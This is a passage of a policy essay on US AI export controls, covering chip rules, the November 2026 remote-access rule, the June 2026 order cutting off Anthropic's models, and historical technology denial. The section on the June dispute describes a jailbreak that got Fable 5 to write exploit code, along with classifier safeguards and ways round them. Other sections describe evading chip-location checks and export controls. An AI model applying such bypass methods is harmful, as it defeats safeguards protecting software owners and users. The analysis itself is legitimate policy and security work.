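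The government collects the payment through a 25% tariff on certain advanced chips entering the United States rather than through that rule, because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports and export-control law forbids charging a fee for a licence application. Chips made in Taiwan for China have to pass through the United States for testing, so they incur the tariff. This gives the government a financial reason to keep approving sales, which could conflict with the licensing agency's duty to refuse dangerous ones.

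Two other initiatives offered partnership without fixing a number of chips. The American AI Exports programme, which Trump created by executive order in July 2025, invites groups of American companies to propose complete packages of chips, data storage, models, security and applications for foreign buyers. The government can support chosen packages with loans and guarantees, but their chips still need any licence the export rules require.

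Pax Silica, which the State Department launched in December 2025, is a declaration on securing supply chains from minerals to data centres. Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Britain, Israel and Australia were early signatories, and the Emirates, Qatar and India joined in the first months of 2026. Like a supplier club, it includes countries that hold important parts of the supply chain, but some members are mainly customers or investors. The declaration is not binding and does not entitle members to chips. In November 2026, the United States put Singapore on a list of countries with a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion", even though Singapore had signed the declaration.

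### Smuggled chips and rented chips

Chinese companies could get American chips outside these deals either by smuggling them or by renting them in another country, which was generally legal.

Estimates of smuggling vary widely. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Court cases give firmer evidence about methods. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three people linked to the server maker Supermicro, alleging that they had used a company in South-East Asia to send servers to China and had set out dummy servers to deceive inspectors.

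The largest suspected case involves Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, cites reports of $12 billion in chip deals between Megaspeed and NVIDIA, and says that some of the chips may have gone to China. Megaspeed denies evading the controls. The figure covers all the reported deals, so it does not show how many chips reached China. NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in May 2025 that there was no evidence of AI chips being diverted. PBS News reported that he told a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026 that he now believed smugglers were moving computers with NVIDIA chips.

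Renting was possible because the Bureau did not count providing computing power over a network as an export. It decided this in 2009 and confirmed it in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. A Chinese company that could not buy an H100 could therefore use one in Malaysia without anyone applying for a licence.

### The rule of November 2026

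The new rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), has been in force since 19 November. It adds two licence requirements, one based on where the chips go and the other on who uses them. Its term for AI is "Super Intelligence", following an executive order.

Sellers now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. They do not need one if the buyer or its ultimate parent company is headquartered in the United States and the Bureau receives monthly reports. The commerce secretary can add more countries after consulting the secretary of state or the national security adviser. Older licence requirements for the Gulf states, Vietnam and others are back in force. Brazil's listing reverses the judgement the United States made in 1999, when it promoted Brazil to the most trusted tier for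 supercomputers.

The second requirement applies to data centres anywhere outside the United States. A company needs a licence to supply chips if it knows that a data centre will use them to provide more than 12 million TPP of computing power to a company whose headquarters, or whose parent's headquarters, are in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. In H100s, that is:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

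The threshold blocks the largest training projects but still permits useful ones. At 40% of their peak rate, 760 H100s would need more than ten years to complete a training run of 10^26 operations, the scale at which the diffusion rule began to control model weights. But the Chinese company DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours to train V3, a leading open model of late 2024, on chips with the same TPP as the H100. That training run would take about five months on 760 of those chips.

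The licence still attaches to the chips, and the Bureau did not declare that renting out computing power is an export. A data-centre owner that switches its chips from serving Thai banks, for example, to serving a Chinese AI company counts as making a new transfer. Morrison Foerster points out that the Bureau adds together data centres that are networked to work as one, so an operator cannot avoid the licence requirement by splitting a cluster between two linked buildings. Operators that already served such customers above the threshold have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. Officials will judge applications case by case. Recommendation systems for online shops and social media are exempt.

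The table shows how the diffusion rule and its replacement would treat the same transactions.

| Transaction | Diffusion rule | November 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|
| A Polish company buys 5,000 H100s for Poland | Licence, within Poland's cap | No licence |
| A Malaysian company buys 5,000 H100s for Malaysia | Licence, within Malaysia's cap | Licence |
| An American company buys 5,000 H100s for Malaysia | Licence or approved-operator status | No licence, but monthly reports |
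| A Chinese company rents 1,000 H100s from a German company in Germany | No licence for the rental | Licence for the chips used |

The Bureau deleted the worldwide licence requirement, the national caps and the control on model weights. It kept an exception that lets private companies outside the embargoed countries receive chips for development, manufacturing or storage. It also kept the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips. Without that reach, the United States could hardly control a Taiwanese-made chip in a German data centre.

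### Evading, contesting and reversing the controls

The diffusion rule restricted chips mainly by their destination and where the buyer was based. The new data-centre control depends on who owns the customer using the chips remotely. A Chinese company can therefore no longer legally rent a large foreign cluster without a licence, and would have to hide its ownership to do so. That may not be very hard. An inspector can count the chips in a building, but a customer's ownership appears only in company records, which a shell company can disguise. A customer could also rent 700 H100s from each of several unconnected data centres, which is a poor way to train one large model but works well for running many copies of a finished one.

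The exemption for recommendation systems has a similar weakness. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, runs recommendation systems and develops advanced AI models, and could use the same chips for both.

Published tiers are easier to contest than private deals. India could compare its cap with Malta's because both were published, and the 17 EU countries in the middle group could all object to the same classification. A country that gets fewer chips than the Emirates under a negotiated deal has no published standard to appeal to. Under either system, foreign buyers can get little help from American courts, because US law exempts most export-control decisions from the usual judicial review. The November rule came into force before its public comment period, which runs until 19 January 2027.

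It is also unclear who is responsible for the rule. In its announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Bureau says the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it. "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS," a Council on Foreign Relations fellow said, according to Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*.

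A press release was enough to stop the diffusion rule, though its legal removal took a year and a half. A deal can end just as suddenly if officials stop granting licences. But the buyer can withhold something in return, such as the Emirates' investment in American data centres, which gives wealthy buyers some protection that countries on a published list lack. Under either system, chips already delivered are much harder to take back.

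### Reactions to the rule

Singapore, which was on the list, was conciliatory and quickly began negotiating its own terms. Its ministries said they were studying the measure and talking to the companies affected. *S'pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use* (Tham, 2026) reports that Prime Minister Lawrence Wong offered to help American officials check how companies in Singapore used AI chips. Within two days of the announcement, the two governments had agreed to follow up on arrangements for "trusted access" to American technology, according to CNA's *Singapore, US agree to follow up on arrangements* (2026).

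Malaysia, which has attracted nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021, accepted only part of the rule. Its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told data centres to comply and said the government would inform all 117 approved projects of the requirements. But he had received no evidence that any tenant had illegally re-exported chips, and added, "We cannot simply accuse" (AsiaOne, *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*, 2026). Two weeks later he told parliament that Malaysia lacked proper records of who was importing the chips and had asked Washington for a list (AsiaOne, *Malaysia asks US for names of firms importing advanced Nvidia chips*, 2026).

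Johari's complaint is fair. Under the rule, countries that "tolerate evasion" could face import restrictions and tighter chip controls, yet the reports it requires go to Washington. Malaysia could be punished for failing to catch shipments that American officials know more about than its own customs service does.

Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, said the country would accept American conditions on what American companies make there, but would reject any condition that kept Chinese or other foreign companies from investing and producing chips for their own markets (The Straits Times, *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms*, 2026). The November rule does not forbid such investment. Anwar was setting a limit for the wider negotiations, in which he had already met Trump.

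The rule removed the caps that NVIDIA had fought in 2025, but it created a new legal concern for data-centre operators. NVIDIA warned its customers that they could be sued for serving Chinese clients (Morales, 2026, *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule*). Morrison Foerster's lawyers consider some of the Bureau's claims about the legality of past rentals "contestable". Since 2009, the Bureau's published position had been that cloud computing was not an export. Operators relied on that position, so they have a good case against punishment for rentals that ended before the rule.

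Supporters of tighter controls wanted Congress to settle the matter. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22. The Act would put remote access directly under export-control law, and a later administration could not repeal it on its own. The same month the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a bill that would let Congress block chip sales to China much as it can block arms sales. After the November rule, House Democrats asked for records on whether officials had mishandled the Megaspeed investigation, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026).

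## Separating civilian from military AI, and the June 2026 model cut-off

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June 2026, the American AI company Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department requiring an export licence before any foreign national could use its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) reports that Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were American, so it switched both models off for everyone. The controls lasted 18 days.

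Earlier US controls covered chips and, on paper, copies of model weights. This one restricted use of a model over the internet. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) calls it the first time the United States enforced export controls on access to an AI model. It is also the best test so far of whether a government can share a model's civilian uses while withholding its military ones.

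### One model in two versions

Anthropic had announced its first Mythos model on 7 April, limiting it to selected customers because it could outdo human experts at finding and exploiting software flaws (Gillies and Ma, 2026, *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns U.S. restrictions on new Anthropic AI*). About 50 organizations got access through Project Glasswing, a programme for repairing important software before attackers could find the flaws. On 2 June Anthropic added 150 more in 15 countries (Bloomberg, 2026, *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups*). It chose partners whose software would be catastrophic to lose. It estimated in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

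A private company had thus drawn up its own list of countries. Capital Brief's *Anthropic expands Mythos to 200 organisations, Australia among new partners*, citing the Financial Times, names 15 partner countries. All but India and Switzerland had been among the 18 allies that the diffusion rule favoured.

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a few Glasswing partners. Both products use the same underlying model. Fable 5 has strong safeguards that block requests for help with cyberattacks, and Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards so that defenders can use its full abilities.

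### The dispute over the jailbreak

Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and sells it computing power, had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards (a "jailbreak"). They got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said the jailbreak gave users "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. A White House official called the controls "a last resort", according to Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*.

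Anthropic replied that the researchers had essentially asked the model to read some code and fix its flaws. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that eight other models, including Anthropic's own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could all write the same demonstration when given the same task. Nearly 80 security experts sided with Anthropic in an open letter, which described Anthropic's models as good at finding flaws but "not uniquely good".

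Anthropic had an interest in this result, but outsiders could repeat the test because those models were already in use elsewhere. The result shows that this particular finding was harmless, though the same trick might still unlock something worse, which may have been what worried officials. Still, an export control makes sense only if foreigners cannot get the same thing from someone else, and the government published no evidence that they couldn't. Four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, asked about this in a letter of 18 June, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the "Claude Mythos 5"* (2026). A month later Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee that the government had assessed the risks itself, but gave no details.

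### How the controls ended

On 26 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, exempted a list of trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The exemption also covered the foreign employees of those partners and of Anthropic. American organizations that run or defend critical infrastructure regained access first. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", and the controls on Fable 5 stayed in place, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

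The same day, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol only to a small group of partners at the government's request. It had shared the partners' names with officials, and it called the limit a short-term step. Critics had suspected the administration of singling out Anthropic, which the Pentagon had blacklisted earlier in the year. The limit on OpenAI weakens that suspicion a little, though OpenAI received a request before launch, while Anthropic received an order three days after launch.

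Lutnick lifted both controls on 30 June. According to Stanciuc (2026) in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*, Anthropic agreed in return to look for and fix security risks, report malicious activity to the government and help develop standards for future models. It also promised officials earlier access to its most capable models and to their safeguards.

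### Is using a model an export?

The department acted through an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it now needs a licence. Officials had often used such letters to stop chip sales to particular Chinese buyers. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds for this letter. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. The export regulations also allow controls where goods might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Nobody had used that second provision against all foreigners before, and it is hard to see how it applies to users with no apparent link to those services, such as a Canadian hospital.

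Rozenshtein distinguishes three things that officials might have tried to control.

| Object of control | Who would lose access | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | Anthropic's foreign staff, and anyone given a copy | Ordinary users never receive the weights, so they could carry on using the model |
| Particular answers, such as attack code | Foreigners who ask for them | The June order specified no such answers |
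| Any use of the model | Every foreign user | The Bureau had long held that using software over a network is not an export |

The order took the third option. Under the regulations, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. But a Fable 5 user sends a question and gets an answer without seeing the weights or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* says it is "a considerable stretch" to call that a release.

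The government's best reply would be that access to a model transfers some of the technology through distillation, in which a rival asks the model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. The essay counters that engineers can, with effort, work out a program's source code from the version a computer runs, yet the rules don't treat giving that version to a foreigner in the United States as an export. This is a persuasive reading of the existing rules, but it leaves open whether Congress should change them. The House had already passed a bill to cover remote access that January.

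Legion LegalTech, an American company that used Fable 5 and has employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the order, and the government lifted it a week later. The legal doubts about the order may matter less than what it showed companies the government could do. A separate executive order of 2 June lets developers voluntarily show the government a new model up to 30 days before release. When a congressman asked Kessler what would happen if a company declined, he said companies now knew that the Bureau had "tools at our disposal" (S&P Global (2026)). He also confirmed that other departments had not given the letter the review they give licence applications.

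### Reactions abroad

The diffusion rule had put Canada in the top group and Russia in the bottom one. The June order put both in the same class, along with every other country except the United States.

Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said, "Nobody has done anything wrong in the situation", but added that it would be wrong not to learn from it and diversify. The European Commission said that such measures should not discriminate against partners. Its vice-president Henna Virkkunen called Europe "an economic opportunity, not a security risk", according to Xinhua's *EU official says Europe not security risk after U.S. AI access cut* (2026). She had used almost the same words about chips 17 months earlier.

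*The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) collects reactions to the cut-off, most of which led to a demand for home-grown AI. The British MP Al Carns complained that hospitals, companies and researchers had lost a model they were already testing. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, said that a nation dependent on others for technology could be "unplugged overnight". Sandra Wachter, an Oxford law professor, said that Europeans had always known they depended on American technology but had "never really felt" it.

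The order hurt people who had no dispute with the US government most, because they were the ones who had come to rely on the models. A Chinese intelligence service could use a Chinese model to find software flaws.

### AI against the four nuclear tests

Civilian nuclear power can be partly separated from weapons because the material is scarce, the important plants are few, and inspectors can measure what is in them and have a legal right to enter. How far AI meets these conditions depends mostly on whether the developer keeps the model's weights on servers it controls or publishes them.

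Advanced chips are scarce, but that mainly limits training. Once a model is trained, copying its weights costs almost nothing, so it stays scarce only while its developer keeps the weights secret and nobody else has trained an equivalent. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* reports that two Chinese companies published models for anyone to download in the week of the cut-off. It also describes a test by Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, in which models attempt a simulated multi-step cyberattack. Anthropic's restricted Mythos Preview finished it in three of ten tries and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in two, which is no real difference with so few tries.

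A closed model is easier to control than uranium because it is held at fewer sites. Anthropic disabled two models worldwide in an evening, which no government could do to the world's reactors. But this works only while the developer and its partners hold all the copies. A published model can run in any building with enough chips, and nobody has a list of those buildings.

The nuclear comparison fails worst on measurement. Researchers can measure how good a model is at finding software flaws, but that skill is equally useful to defenders and attackers. Suppose an engineer wants to secure a hospital's records system. The model reads the code, finds a place where the program accepts data without checking it properly, and writes an input that triggers the fault to confirm that it is real. The engineer then repairs the code. An attacker needs the same work from the model, but sends the input to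 the hospital instead of repairing the code. Only the engineer has the hospital's permission, and nothing in the code or the request reliably shows that.

AI use is easier to inspect than nuclear plants in one way, because a company that runs a model can check every request. Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days for this purpose. But the inspector is the supplier, which answers to one government. Britain's institute helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch at Anthropic's invitation, but no foreign state has a right to run such tests. If a user downloads a model and runs it privately, nobody inspects the requests.

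A government can therefore partly separate civilian from military uses of a model that stays on its developer's servers by monitoring users' requests, but it can hardly do so once a model's weights are published.

### Sorting by size, place and customer

Developers and governments have tried or proposed several ways of giving some people access and not others. Compute thresholds sort models by how much arithmetic went into training them. For the usual kind of language model, a common estimate is:

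training operations ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens

Tokens are the word fragments in the training data. For each weight, the computer does about two operations to process a token and four to work out how the weight should change. Training a model with 500 billion weights on 33 trillion tokens therefore takes about 10^26 operations, the level at which the diffusion rule would have controlled a model's weights.

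Unlike the June order, the threshold is easy to state in advance and hard to dispute. But it measures how much computing went into training a model, not how dangerous the model is. If better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability to a third each year, a model that takes 10^26 operations today would take about a ninth of that in two years, and the rule would no longer cover it. A distilled model can also gain ability from a larger one that took far more computing to train. And no computing threshold could distinguish Fable 5 from Mythos 5, because the same training produced both.

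The diffusion rule relied mainly on approved data centres to protect chips and model weights abroad. Guards, audits and staff checks make it harder to steal a model from the building, but they don't stop a customer in another country from logging in and using it. Nobody in the June dispute suggested that Anthropic's buildings were insecure.

Chip location checks address smuggling. A trusted server sends a chip a coded question and times the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 km a second, so:

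greatest possible distance = 200,000 km/s × round-trip time ÷ 2

A reply within 10 milliseconds puts the chip no more than 1,000 km away. A chip in Beijing, about 4,500 km from Singapore, would need at least 45 milliseconds to answer a server there. Its owner cannot fake a nearby location by slowing the signal, because delays only make a chip seem farther away. But the owner could extract the secret key the chip uses to sign its replies and put it in another machine near the server. Slow networks would also cause false alarms. And because the check locates only the chip and not its user, it would miss a Chinese company renting time on chips in Malaysia.

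The June order broke down over checking users' identities. An internet address shows only roughly where a connection comes from, and people can disguise it by routing the connection through another country. Even an accurate location is weak evidence of nationality, since a Canadian engineer working in Seattle appears to be in the United States. The order exempted foreigners with permanent residence, so Anthropic would have needed immigration papers as well as passports. Many customers are companies that build the model into their own products, and Anthropic may never learn who uses those products.

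With months to prepare, an AI company could check identity documents as banks do. That would be slow and intrusive for hundreds of millions of people, and a determined spy service could still borrow an identity or set up a shell company. Checking 200 organizations is much more practical. The second letter was in effect an admission of this, because it cleared named organizations together with their foreign employees and no longer sorted those employees by passport.

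### Withholding a single ability

A developer can also let everyone use a model but withhold its dangerous capabilities. Anthropic does this while the model is running, using smaller AI systems called classifiers to check requests and answers and block those that seem to ask for or give help with an attack. If the classifiers block a request to Fable 5, the weaker Opus 4.8 answers it instead.

Because attack and repair look so alike, Anthropic sets the classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless. With this safety margin, a small jailbreak will usually unlock only something harmless, and Anthropic puts the Amazon finding in this category. A more serious jailbreak would unlock one harmful task, and a universal one would unlock a range of them. No tester had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 by the end of June, but Anthropic expects someone eventually will, and it thinks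 no developer can prevent every kind of jailbreak.

After the June order, it trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also interrupts legitimate users' ordinary programming more often, including when they are trying to repair their own software. A patient attacker can still keep trying new wordings.

Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, limited its model's hacking ability earlier, during training. The Next Web reported in October 2026, in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, that the company had removed cyberattack material from the model's training. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, so it failed about twice as often but still passed most of the test.

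This method has an advantage over classifiers on the developer's servers, which do nothing once the weights are public. The gap in the model's knowledge is in the weights themselves, so every copy has it. But users can train a published model further, and anyone with a collection of attack code could try to restore the missing skill. *The Open Weight Paradox*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, estimates that adapting a leading model to a special purpose, even a military one, can cost as little as $200.

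### Release in stages

In a staged release, the developer gives the full model to organizations it has vetted, waits while they repair their software, and then releases a version with safeguards to the public. This approach does not require anyone to separate good requests from bad ones. Anthropic went from a handful of users to a public version in less than three months, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). It kept the two levels afterwards, and in September it released Fable 5.1 to everyone and Mythos 5.1 only to vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and the life sciences.

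Excluded countries gain more from this arrangement than from most supplier clubs, because repairs to widely used software also protect people who never had access to the model. But the partners are mostly large, and a country whose hospitals or power stations run on unusual local software gets little help. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, objects that almost everyone outside Silicon Valley and a small part of Washington has little say in such decisions. The vetting also has to work at every partner, since one dishonest employee with an account could misuse the model.

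The head start is also short. The security experts said in their June open letter that Chinese open-weight models were only months behind the best American ones, according to Bracy. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was about to join Project Glasswing when the June order arrived. It got Mythos 5 in September, three months after the first partners, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026). If the experts were right, that delay may have used up much of ENISA's time to prepare.

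## Whether denial slows excluded states or drives them to build their own

Supporters of export controls say that an excluded state gets the technology later than it would have if suppliers had kept selling. Critics say that denial creates the demand, money and political will for the state to build its own substitute, and that its former suppliers then have little influence over it.

To test either claim, one has to guess what would have happened without denial. The delay is the difference between two dates, and only one of them is on record:

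delay = date the state got the technology − date it would have got it with suppliers' help

Critics' claim that denial drives states to build their own technology would be supported if a state spent more on its own version after a refusal than it had planned to, and kept using that version once foreign goods were on sale again. Denial can also slow a country at first and drive it to build its own later. The country may wait ten years and then have an industry it would never otherwise have built.

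The usual examples favour critics of denial because people remember the excluded states that succeeded in building their own. South Korea and Taiwan, by contrast, dropped their plutonium plans under American pressure and built nothing in their place.

### Bombs, reactors and rockets

| Country | What suppliers withheld | What it had in the end | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | A sample bomb and design data, June 1959 | Nuclear test, October 1964 | 5 years |
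| India | Canadian help with power reactors, May 1974 | Second Rajasthan reactor in service, April 1981 | 7 years |
| India | A large Cray supercomputer, 1987 | PARAM 8000, 1991 | 4 years |
| India | Russian cryogenic rocket technology, July 1993 | Successful flight of its own engine, January 2014 | 20 years |
| Pakistan | A French plutonium plant, 1978 | Bomb-grade uranium, by the mid-1980s | 5 to 7 years |

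The last column overstates the delay that denial caused, since these projects would have taken time even with help.

The Soviet Union promised China a sample bomb in 1957, went back on the promise in June 1959 and withdrew its advisers in the summer of 1960. Chinese engineers named their project 596, after the year and month of the refusal. Mao had already decided to build a bomb in January 1955, following American nuclear threats, so the refusal did not start the program. Before the help stopped, Soviet suppliers had delivered most of the equipment for the enrichment plant at Lanzhou, which made the uranium for the 1964 test. The plutonium project was less advanced at that point and fell years behind. With a sample to copy, China might have tested two or three years sooner, though famine would have slowed the work anyway.

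India's reactors are better evidence of delay. When Canada left after the 1974 test, Indian engineers finished the second Rajasthan reactor themselves and went on building small reactors based on the Canadian design. In the 1980s the government planned to have 10,000 megawatts of nuclear power by 2000, but it reached less than 3,000. South Korea, which could still buy from foreign suppliers, had more than 13,000 megawatts by then. It also learned to build its own reactors and later exported them, so a country can develop its own industry even when foreign suppliers will sell to it. The comparison is rough because South Korea was richer and its economy grew faster. Still, with foreign help India would probably have had more nuclear power and a less independent industry.

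India's supercomputer is the strongest example for critics of denial. The United States refused India the large Cray it wanted and offered a smaller one for weather forecasting. In 1988 the Indian government set up a centre to build a substitute, and by 1991 it had the PARAM 8000. India would hardly have paid for this so soon if it had got the Cray. But although India designed the system that linked the machine's processors, it bought the processors from a British company, Inmos, and nobody stopped the sale.

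India wanted a cryogenic engine, which burns liquid hydrogen and liquid oxygen, to put heavy satellites into high orbits. Russia agreed to sell both engines and the know-how to make them. The United States objected under the missile control rules and imposed sanctions in 1992, and the next year Russia withdrew the know-how but still sold complete engine stages. India's own engine failed on its first flight in 2010 and succeeded in 2014. Russian instruction might have saved India a decade. The delay probably did not make anyone safer, because crews have to load such cold fuels shortly before launch, which makes them a poor choice for missiles. India's long-range missiles use solid fuel, and India tested one with a range of about 2,000 km in 1999.

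Pakistan decided to seek the bomb in January 1972, after losing a war with India and before suppliers had refused it much. It was already pursuing uranium enrichment when France backed out of the deal for the plutonium plant. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a metallurgist who had worked for a Dutch contractor on European centrifuges, brought home designs and a list of suppliers. His buyers then ordered steel tubes from the Netherlands, vacuum valves from Switzerland and electrical inverters from Britain. Export lists covered complete centrifuges but few of their parts. Without denial, Pakistan would probably have had plutonium sooner, under inspection at least at first. Denial also contributed to later proliferation, because Khan's network used the same contacts to sell centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

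Buyers developed substitutes fairly quickly when they could still get the hardest parts to make from abroad, as India did with processors and Pakistan with centrifuge components. The rocket engine, for which India had to learn the difficult engineering on its own, took longest. Five cases cannot prove a rule, but they suggest that it matters whether suppliers control the tools for making a substitute as well as the finished product.

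### Chinese chips since 2022

By that test, the American chip controls should delay China more than the Cray refusal delayed India, because they also cover chipmaking machines.

China wanted its own chips before the United States restricted chip exports. It created a national chip investment fund in 2014, and Huawei, the telecoms company that designs China's leading AI chips, announced its Ascend line in 2018. American pressure brought Chinese chipmakers customers, since Chinese companies had little reason to buy weaker domestic chips while NVIDIA would sell to them. In May 2019 Washington put Huawei on a list of companies that need a licence to receive American technology. The Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网, 2026), in *DeepSeek开源昇腾平台生产级推理代码DeepInfer 已承接V4.1 Flash流量*, describes 2019 as the year when many Chinese technology companies first saw concretely that a single chip could become a barrier.

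SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer, makes most of Huawei's newest processors. It cannot buy extreme ultraviolet machines, so it uses older ones to print fine patterns in several passes, which is slower and costs more. The research group Epoch AI estimates that SMIC's best process fits about half as many transistors into a square millimetre as the Taiwanese process behind NVIDIA's newest chips. Huawei's current chip, the Ascend 950, does about half as much arithmetic as the H100, which NVIDIA began shipping in 2022.

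Memory is the tighter limit for now. An AI chip needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory circuits beside the processor that supply its data quickly. Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million foreign stacks before American controls took effect in December 2024. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, only about 240,000 of them with Chinese high-bandwidth memory. Another 750,000 would use a slower kind that Chinese factories can supply, and about 510,000 would depend on the foreign stockpile or on smuggling. Together the chips would have the computing power of about 880,000 NVIDIA H100s, less than 4% of NVIDIA's output for the year.

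The stockpile should run out in 2026. If Huawei has only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay near 1% of NVIDIA's until 2028. Epoch AI also modeled a very optimistic case, in which China's production of this memory grows 18-fold by the end of 2030. Huawei would still make less than a fifth of what NVIDIA is likely to make in 2028.

*What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (2026) estimates the computing power of one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia. Cottier and Bye counted the cooling units visible in satellite images, then calculated how much heat they could remove and, from that, how much power the computers could draw. They used Huawei's sales figures to estimate which chips were inside. They estimated that the site has the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, with a likely range of 36,000 to 141,000, or about 7% of the computing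 power of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Nearly all the chips are Huawei's Ascend 910Cs. A teardown of that model found a processor made in Taiwan and memory from South Korea, so even a data centre filled with Huawei's own chips probably runs largely on foreign parts.

All this supports the claim that denial slows excluded states. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) expect Huawei to stay about four years behind Nvidia until 2030. Without the controls, Chinese AI companies could have bought Nvidia's best chips, and Huawei could have had its own designs made in Taiwan. The Council on Foreign Relations calculates that exporting three million Nvidia H200s to China in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029.

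Some evidence also supports the critics. According to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026), DeepSeek has published the software it uses to run its V4.1 Flash model for customers on Ascend chips, and other Ascend users can now build on it. NVIDIA's software became good partly because leading AI developers kept finding its faults, and the controls have given Huawei the same kind of customer. Hart (2026), in *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030*, reports $532 billion of planned Chinese investment over five years and says that buyers now avoid American chips even when Washington would license them. If that lasts, allowing sales again will not undo the effect of denying them. But Epoch AI finds that Chinese AI developers still take NVIDIA chips when they can get them, which suggests that the government wants to switch more than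 the engineers do.

DeepSeek's success was in running a finished model. Generating an answer depends heavily on how fast a chip can read its memory. By Epoch AI's rough prices, the better version of the Ascend 950 matches NVIDIA's B300 in memory speed per dollar, though it offers less than a third of the arithmetic. Training is harder. DeepSeek tried to train an earlier model on Ascend chips but could not complete a run, even though Huawei sent engineers to help, and it went back to NVIDIA. Huawei has since done better with its own models. According to Open Source For You's *Huawei Open Sources 505B openPangu AI, Drops Weights And Code* (2026), Huawei did the main training of a 505-billion-parameter model entirely on Ascend chips.

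### Why Chinese models are closer than Chinese chips

China is years behind in chips but only months behind in models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag in models by counting the days since a publicly available closed model first matched the score of the best open-weight model. On 3 December 2026, the best open model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose score Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights in November, and by this method it grows daily until someone releases a better open model.

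In cybersecurity the gap is wider. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that in October the best open model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored about the same as the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. Some of those scores come from only a few tests.

Both figures probably understate the American lead. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Benchmarks can also overstate the abilities of models that are behind. When Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its own staff's work, the open models struggled even with well-defined tasks.

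Even so, the gap in models is far smaller than the gap in chips, partly because production figures exaggerate China's shortage by leaving out the chips Chinese companies imported or rent abroad. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put China's share of the world's AI computing power since 2022 at about 10%, against 72% for the United States. That is a sevenfold gap, compared with a gap of about 25 times between NVIDIA's and Huawei's output in 2026. Rented chips abroad gave China the equivalent of about a million H100s in 2026, more than Huawei will make all year, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026). The November 2026 rule, issued a few weeks after that estimate, is meant to shrink this supply.

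A country's total also matters less for training one model than for everything else. At 40% of peak speed, Huawei's Inner Mongolia site could complete a run of 10^26 operations in about five weeks:

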